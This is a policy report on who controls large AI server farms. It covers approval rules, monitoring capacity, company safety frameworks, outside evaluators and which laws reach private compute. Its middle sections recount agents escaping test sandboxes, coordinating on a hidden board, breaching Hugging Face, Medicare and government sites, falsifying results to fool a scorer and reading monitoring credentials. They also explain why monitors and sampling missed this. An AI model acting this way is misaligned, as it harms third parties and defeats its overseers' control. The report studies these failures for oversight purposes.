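Stopping it is more complicated. An employee can end every job in a minute, but a colleague can start them again. To prevent this, the employee would have to cancel the other two accounts. An employee who wanted to misuse the system could do the same, so the outcome may depend on who acts first.

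The firms have less power to stop the farm. If one firm disconnects its chips, about 47,000 agents keep running. Seven firms would have to leave before the farm fell below half its capacity, and all twelve would have to leave to bring it to zero. The electricity company or the landlord could shut down the whole farm, but would probably not know of any reason to.

One person can also stop the system, but only if that person has the right switch and finds out in time. Someone who redirects the system already knows what is happening, whereas the twelve firms have no way to notice.

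If an approval rule requires *k* out of *n* people to agree to a change, any *k* of them can pass it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it.

| Rule for making a change | Smallest group that can pass it | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three employees | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three employees | 2 | 2 |
| All three employees | 3 | 1 |
| Seven of twelve firms | 7 | 6 |
| Nine of twelve firms | 9 | 4 |
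| All twelve firms | 12 | 1 |

The number of firms needed to pass a change and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of firms, so making it harder to pass a change makes it easier to block one. If shutting down the system also counts as a change, a rule that requires all twelve firms to agree lets a single firm keep a dangerous job running.

Requiring a second person's approval can greatly reduce the risk of misuse. Suppose three employees can direct the system, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to misuse it. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 3 per cent. If two must agree, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent, a hundred times lower. But three people who work in the same office for the same boss are not independent. If the boss can dismiss anyone who refuses an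 order, the boss may be able to misuse the system alone, even without a password.

### What happened at xAI and OpenAI

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. According to its statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the existing review process "was circumvented". The Decoder reports that the change dated from the early hours of 14 May and that xAI restored the old prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode that February. That time, xAI named a former OpenAI employee as the source.

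If xAI's account is true, a change officially needed at least two people, an author and a reviewer, and somebody made this one without the reviewer. xAI had an interest in blaming a rogue employee rather than a manager. But an order from one manager would also mean that very few people could change what Grok told its users.

The public noticed quickly because Grok posts its answers where anyone can read them. A similar change to agents working inside a company could go unnoticed for much longer. After the incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only if they are the ones Grok uses.

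In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the decision last. Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for his return, but the company would have been worth little without its staff.

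The employees were a check on OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the chief executive, so this does not prove that employees are a check on whoever runs an AI company. Staff can also protect a leader from oversight. Their threat worked because OpenAI needed nearly all of them. If a farm's agents were so reliable that four people could give them all the help they needed, the owner could replace those four in a week.

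### Who has the votes at SpaceX and Meta

At some of the largest farms, one shareholder has enough votes to decide the outcome alone. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. investingLive (2026) reports that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, Musk held 12.3 per cent of Class A and 93.6 per cent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 per cent of the votes. These figures imply that if he kept his shares, he would still have a majority after SpaceX issued three new Class A shares for every existing share of either class.

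Other shareholders cannot remove him either. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which the overseers of several funds complained that only Class B holders can dismiss Musk, so he would have to vote for his own removal. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of its filing, confirms that he can elect most of the board through his Class B shares alone. In 2024, Musk said he wanted about 25 per cent of the votes at Tesla, his car company, before making it a leader in AI. He wrote that this would be enough for influence, "but not so much that I can't be overturned", a limit he has not applied to SpaceX.

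Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13 per cent of the company and controls about 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Colossus 2 and Prometheus are among the five largest known AI farms, and each belongs to a company where one man can win any ordinary shareholder vote.

Controlling the votes does not let either man start a job himself. He would have to order someone to do it. But both men also run their companies, so an employee who refuses cannot appeal to a board that is free to overrule his boss. Musk's votes also give him no control over other companies' models, so his final say over the chips in Colossus 1 does not give him Anthropic's weights.

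### Whether pooling spreads control

All these arrangements spread the cost, but they spread control only when a contributor has something the system needs and nobody can easily replace. Blue Owl's investors own most of the buildings at Hyperion but have no part in running the AI. Each participant in Covenant-72B held the whole model, but the run could continue if any one of them left. The Agora run came closer to spreading control because its machines together held stages the model needed, though the company's software decided which machine held which stage.

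Pooling can concentrate control in fewer people. Twelve firms with separate farms of 10,000 chips would need twelve sets of administrators, and a rogue employee at one firm could direct about 4,300 agents. If the firms pool their chips and keep three administrators, the same employee can direct twelve times as many. Each firm may also watch less closely because it can assume another is doing so.

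The twelve firms would have a better arrangement if they encrypted the weights and divided the key into twelve pieces, so that any seven pieces could unlock the model and six would reveal nothing. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1970s. No employee could then load the model without the firms' consent. The protection is weaker once the model is running, because the chips have to work on the decrypted weights. An administrator with enough access might copy the weights from memory or change the model's instructions, so the firms would have to protect the running machines too.

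### Shared command and its costs

Garrido-Merchán builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had shared and managed successfully, some for centuries. She found that the people affected by the rules could usually help change them, that those who monitored the resource answered to its users, and that penalties grew with the seriousness of the offence. The comparison has limits, because a fisherman can see how many boats his neighbour has sent out, but a firm that supplies chips cannot see what they are computing.

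Requiring several people to approve a change is the most direct remedy. If the twelve firms chose approvers from different companies, no single boss could order them all to agree. The rule would have to cover new weights, new instructions and changes to the approval software, since an administrator who can edit that software can approve anything. Even a perfect rule would cover only the orders people give, and would not detect a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in the weights to serve one person or group.

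Open logs would let contributors check what the approvers had agreed to. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that its developers are training on chips donated by a foundation, with the code, experiments and training logs public during the run. The developers also published the score they expect the model to reach when this stage of training ends on 1 December. A result far from the prediction would give outsiders reason to ask questions.

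A log of the agents' work is harder to share, because it would contain the private business of twelve competitors. The firms could instead share a shorter record of who started each job, which weights and instructions it used, and how many chips it took. An administrator could falsify that too, so each firm should also measure the electricity and traffic of its own machines. If the record showed the farm idle at night while all twelve meters showed full power, the firms would have reason to investigate.

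Contributors could also vote on changes. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, which was not yet in operation when the network last updated it in August 2026, would let up to 32 large stakeholders vote on a change after the Triumvirate had approved it. They could cancel the change if 51 per cent voted against it, or bring it into force at once if 75 per cent voted in favour. Otherwise it would take effect after one or two days. So two members of the Triumvirate could still pass anything that an approved proposer had put forward, if the other voters overlooked it. Requiring the 32 to vote in favour would share control much more widely.

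The usual objection is that all this takes time, and nobody would want to wait for a vote if AI agents were doing something harmful. Under Bittensor's plan, a change could take up to nine days, seven for the Triumvirate and two for the others. In that time, the agents on the twelve firms' farm would work about 11 million hours, which would take one full-time American worker more than 6,000 years.

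For emergencies of that kind, the firms could allow any one of them to halt the system but require seven votes to restart it. ENS, an organisation that manages names on the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar division when it set up a council that can cancel malicious proposals but cannot make its own. The council's power expires after two years so that it cannot become a permanent veto.

If each of the twelve firms could stop the farm on its own and did so needlessly once every two years, whether by mistake or to hurt a rival, the farm would go down six times a year. The firms could reduce the damage by letting any one of them stop the farm for only a few hours and requiring a second firm's agreement to extend the shutdown.

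Some emergencies call for redirecting the agents rather than stopping them. If the agents were defending a hospital's network against an attack, switching them off might be what the attacker wanted, and the operator might need to give them new instructions within minutes. An emergency rule that lets one employee do so would again allow a single person to direct the agents. The firms could accept that risk for a few hours if the software alerted all twelve of them immediately and restored the old instructions unless someone from a different company confirmed the change.

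## What human oversight requires and how it fails

The twelve firms' approval rules help only if someone notices the agents doing something wrong. Human oversight requires information, understanding, time, the authority to stop the system, and the willingness to use that authority. Any of these can be missing even when the others are present.

When a farm records only who started each job and how much power it drew, even excellent engineers lack the information to tell what the agents did. They have the same problem if the agents can edit the record.

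A complete record is of little use to people who cannot interpret it. Suppose a log shows that an agent saved 400 small files in an unusual folder. The files could be a backup or messages to another agent, and a reviewer who sees only the log may not be able to tell which.

Even a good reviewer with a clear record of what the agents did can be too late to stop them. For example, agents could empty a company's bank account in four minutes, and the reviewer might not read the log until the next morning.

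Staff often can't act on a problem until they reach someone with the authority to approve a response. A night engineer may see the problem at once but need permission from a manager who isn't answering the phone.

Willingness to intervene is the hardest requirement to judge from outside. A manager may let a computing job run because stopping it would delay a product, because the last six alarms were false, or because the system is doing what the manager wants. Staff who know it should be stopped may keep quiet for fear of being fired.

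### How many reviewers a farm would need

If people check every action, the number of reviewers at work at any moment has to be:

*reviewers = agents × actions per minute per agent × minutes to review one action*

If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute and a reviewer needs two minutes per action, checking every action takes 2,000 reviewers at a time. Staffing those positions day and night would require about 9,700 employees, roughly twice as many as it would take to match the agents' working hours. The farm of 10,000 H100s, with its 4,300 agents, would need 8,600 reviewers at a time, which hardly any owner would pay for.

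A 1 per cent sample needs only 20 reviewers at a time, but it leaves about 1.4 million actions a day unseen. How much that matters depends on how many steps the harmful work takes. If the software picks actions at random, the chance that the sample contains none of *n* harmful steps is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise only one in ten of the harmful steps they see, because a single step often looks ordinary out of context.

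| Harmful steps | Chance that none is in the sample | Chance that reviewers recognise none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching long campaigns and poor at catching a single quick act, such as sending a file to a stranger.

The usual alternative is to have another AI model read everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. If this monitor raised a false alarm on one action in 1,000, the 1,000 agents would set off 1,440 false alarms a day. Checking them would take six people on eight-hour shifts if each alarm took two minutes, or 90 people if each took half an hour. The monitor may also miss suspicious actions, particularly if it is a copy of the model it is watching.

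### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with reduced safeguards. Agents that should have worked alone in sealed test environments escaped, found each other on an unapproved message board, and looked for ways to cheat on the test.

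Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

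The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date Hugging Face cut off the agents is from the blogger Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on an earlier board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
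| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; its repairs happen to wipe the board |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
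| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and contained it in about two days. It did not know who was responsible when it went to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found out that the attackers were its own agents nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board.

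All five requirements failed to some degree. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting, but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says it improved a monitor with hindsight while reviewing the logs, so this estimate may be too optimistic.

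Even random sampling would probably have caught some of the attack. Dubach added up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account of it and got 17,613 actions over about five days. A 1 per cent sample would have contained about 176 of them. If the actions were evenly spaced, the first would have appeared in the sample within an hour on average. A reviewer who recognised one in ten as part of the attack would have spotted the first within about seven hours on average.

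The agents also interfered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had made small falsifications to fool the test's automatic scorer. Axios reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

People failed to understand what was happening because they each knew different things. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May, so they fixed the outage and let testing resume. The outside investigators, who had six days on site, also struggled with the amount of material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and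 reliability than human researchers".

More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but another gave it a six-minute deadline, and it went ahead. A person reading the board live would have had six minutes to understand the exchange and stop it.

On 27 June, the on-call staff saw an alert and decided that the test did not need to stop. That may have been an honest mistake, but there are signs of a wider reluctance to slow testing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, cites a New York Times report that employees had warned managers months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

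OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they no longer need to be sure that something is wrong before stopping it. But 1,000 agents each acting once a minute would still take 30,000 actions in that half-hour.

### Medicare, US government sites and Anthropic's tests

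In June 2026, another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI left the case off a list of incidents it published a few days later.

In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory that studies AI behaviour, found them, and OpenAI confirmed them in September.

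On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so the public may have learned of some breaches more than three months late. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its old records. METR is investigating these breaches as well, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

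OpenAI did not stop its agents while they were inside Hugging Face, Medicare or the US government sites. Its best result was on its own network, where an alert on 19 July led staff to begin shutting down the tests the same day. These cases are a skewed sample, because an intrusion that staff stop in its first minute probably never makes the news, and one that nobody notices can't. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleged 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no court has tested that number yet.

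### What the companies have committed to in writing

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). A score of 0 per cent means the framework does not mention the criterion, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest standard. Each area had one initial scorer, and two other researchers reviewed all the scores.

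The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median score for governance was 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees independent of a team check whether it follows the rules. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

A framework that combined the best existing answer to each governance criterion would score 75 per cent. Companies have therefore together written down much of what good governance requires, but none has adopted all of it.

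The scores measure written frameworks, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety report its framework had promised. Comparing the companies with nuclear power also lowers their scores, because that industry had decades to develop its practices. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

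A 2026 revision of the study still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

The twelve are also the companies that chose to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that six others promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not produced it, and that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework. A private farm owner who downloads a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek gets no safety policy with it and has made no such commitment either.

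### Pauses and a shelved model

Companies have also paused work voluntarily. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, moved staff to safety and security work, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

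In September, an OpenAI agent again got past its restrictions. The Associated Press reported that the company then paused training of its latest models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions cost money, and they are good evidence that managers at a leading company have the authority to stop the system and are sometimes willing to do so. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before customers could use it. But its main pauses in training came after an intrusion, and the September incident followed weeks of work on new safeguards. By then, OpenAI was also under heavy pressure from the press, its own staff and several state attorneys general.

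### What became of the promised outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators doubt how well their tests can predict AI behaviour in the real world.

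For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models and described how they monitored their own use of AI. The companies approved which confidential facts METR could publish.

Control over publication became the main dispute in the autumn too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions. It kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

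Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", though Anthropic had not settled the details. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Depending on Anthropic for other work would give Accenture a reason to be lenient.

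The agreement with METR looks stronger. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk team. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of the models' design. The company can ask for redactions only in categories defined in advance.

A separate METR review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what such access can achieve. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic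 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot", partly so that competitors could not copy what was driving the speed-up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR on evidence they cannot see.

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
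|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Access to agreed records of that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

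These terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

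In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls the evaluators good choices but observes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the job closest to an internal audit. METR's task is also narrower than what METR thinks an incident investigation requires. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

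Apollo did win one useful right, which is to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told the team, Apollo can report the refusal.

However, employees may hesitate to talk at all. Before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, for what it called breaches of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them say in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of them also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

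By December 2026, both companies had taken steps to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's written terms with METR were fairly close to what it had promised, while OpenAI had begun with short, narrow pilots. If Apollo's four months started in mid-November, they will end in March 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the evaluators will find what the companies miss.

### An owner with no one to answer to

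Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a private owner with a downloaded model, ten engineers, no safety staff and no customers. Hugging Face would still have noticed the attack and cut off access. But it did not know who was behind the attack until OpenAI found the link and got in touch. A private owner might never have looked for a link, or could have found one and kept quiet. The police would then have had to trace the attack themselves.

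The Australian government appears to have learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI, which took more than two months to report it even with a security team and a public reputation to protect. An owner who never reviewed the logs would have had nothing to report, and the intrusion might have stayed secret permanently.

Such an owner would also have faced less pressure to stop. At OpenAI, employees complained to managers, reporters heard about it, and evaluators asked for access. Ten engineers who depend on one person for their salaries are less likely to complain, and no outside evaluator would know to ask for access to the farm.

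Most private owners would not run the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI. Its agents were told to break into software, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that its normal product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. An owner who uses agents for bookkeeping and gives them sensible instructions may never see anything similar.

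Owners also have selfish reasons to watch their agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the company's own network. Basic oversight is also affordable. If an AI monitor checked all 4,300 agents on a farm of 10,000 H100s and raised a false alarm on one action in 1,000, about 26 people could review the alarms, spending two minutes on each. On the earlier assumptions, the same farm would already need 180 people to help the agents with their work.

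A self-interested owner would use those 26 people mainly to protect the farm. They might well catch an agent stealing the owner's passwords, but the owner would have less reason to stop one quietly harming a stranger, and no reason if the owner had ordered the harm.

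## Which laws reach a private server farm and which do not

As of late 2026, whether the law requires the owner of a private server farm to watch an AI system depends on who trained the model, how much money that company makes, where the chips are and who rents them. For example, a company that trains a leading model in California has to tell the state about the risks it finds in using the model internally, but another company in the state that downloads a model and runs it on 50,000 chips may not have to report anything.

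### What "unregulated compute" means

Every server farm has to obey planning, electricity and tax laws. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not people use an AI system to commit them, but police usually enforce those laws after the harm is done.

In this report, compute is unregulated when no law requires anyone to tell a public authority what AI the chips run or for whom, to get permission to run it, or to keep it within set limits.

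Local planning review is often the public's only chance to question a server farm before it is built, and developers can sometimes avoid it. The Stratos project, a very large data centre campus planned for Box Elder County, Utah, went through the Military Installation Development Authority instead of the county's ordinary zoning process. The Authority is a state body that can take over planning powers inside its project areas. Even a full county review would probably not have covered the AI, because planners deal with land, water, traffic and noise.

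Local governments in California can do little more, because the state's main AI safety law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how the leading developers manage catastrophic risk.

The rules that do deal with AI or with chips each have a trigger, and a farm that avoids the trigger avoids the rule.

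| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training above the same amount, with a connection to New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Duties on these models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
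| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts of IT power | In force |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 megawatt of IT power, or 10 if the owner is the only user | Introduced in November 2025 |
| US remote-access rule | Supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries | In force since 19 November 2026, as an interim rule |
| White House accord | Signing it | Voluntary |

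### California and New York

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s would reach that amount in about two months, while a farm of 750 would need more than ten years.

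Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who work on such risks for reporting a serious danger.

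"Large" frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

The law covers internal use better than one might expect from a transparency law. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself never has to publish the report that accompanies a release. But a large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

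In these summaries, the company describes what it chose to assess and what it concluded. The public cannot obtain them through a records request, and SB 53 gives the state no express power to enter a server farm or read its logs.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some important cases. It requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A cyberattack that an owner orders and closely supervises doesn't fit the last description. The owner would be breaking other laws, but SB 53 would not have required the company to assess that risk. The law therefore covers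 an AI system that acts on its own much better than one that obeys a dangerous owner.

The reporting duty is also narrow. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm on the catastrophic scale. The attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody died, could count only as the fourth kind, where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. That kind excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies.

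The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic pays SpaceX about that much every 35 minutes for computing power. A fine of this size would not change a large company's plans, although the publicity of a lawsuit might.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in most respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks, transparency reports and definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules.

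New York also comes closer than California to a register of AI systems. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The company must renew the statement every two years and whenever the model changes owner. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that privately held companies must say who owns them. The duty covers operating a model as well as releasing it, so a company that keeps its model in-house must still comply unless it stays out of New York.

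Both laws apply to whoever trained the model, so they do not reach a firm that only runs somebody else's. Many useful open-weight models also took too little computation to train to be covered. DeepSeek R1 is built on a model that uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. R1's later training added far too little to reach the threshold.

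Running the model on more chips does not change this number. A farm with ten copies of R1 and a farm with a million have the same status under both laws, although the second could do the work of a large city. The California Legislature recognized part of the problem in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

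### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act puts duties on a company that places a general-purpose model on the European market. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which makes them a far more serious threat than California's.

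The Act is less clear about a company that uses its own model internally. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the law, the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

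Suppose a company in Paris trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses it only to write software for its next product. A regulator could argue that the work is essential to a product, and that a model with systemic risk never qualifies for the exemption anyway. The company could reply that the recital cannot create a duty missing from the articles, and that it never placed the model on the market. I don't think either argument is clearly right.

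The same company in Texas has no European duties as a model provider if its model never reaches the European market.

Under the Act, a European firm that runs a downloaded model is a deployer, and its duties depend mainly on what it uses the system for. Using AI to screen job applicants, for example, falls into a high-risk category with its own rules. Running 20,000 agents does not by itself trigger any duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm would become the provider of a modified model if it retrained the original with more than a third of the computing power first used to train it, but few owners would need to retrain a model that much.

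### Rules that depend on electricity

The EU and the UK also regulate data centres as buildings. These rules apply from low levels of electrical power, whatever the owner's revenue.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and other data each year. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so about 390 chips are enough to reach the threshold. The report shows that a farm exists and how much energy it uses, but not whether it stores a bank's records or runs a million AI agents.

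The UK's security bill, as ministers introduced it in November 2025, would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of IT power, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. Operators would have to protect their systems and report serious cyber incidents, sending a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. A farm of 10,000 H100s would need almost 13 megawatts, so the bill would cover it even if its owner had no customers.

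The bill is meant to keep data centres running and keep intruders out. An operator could meet every requirement while its AI agents attacked somebody else, because the farm itself would still be secure. Still, British and European officials would have an address and a contact for each large site, which the American laws do not provide.

### The US remote-access rule

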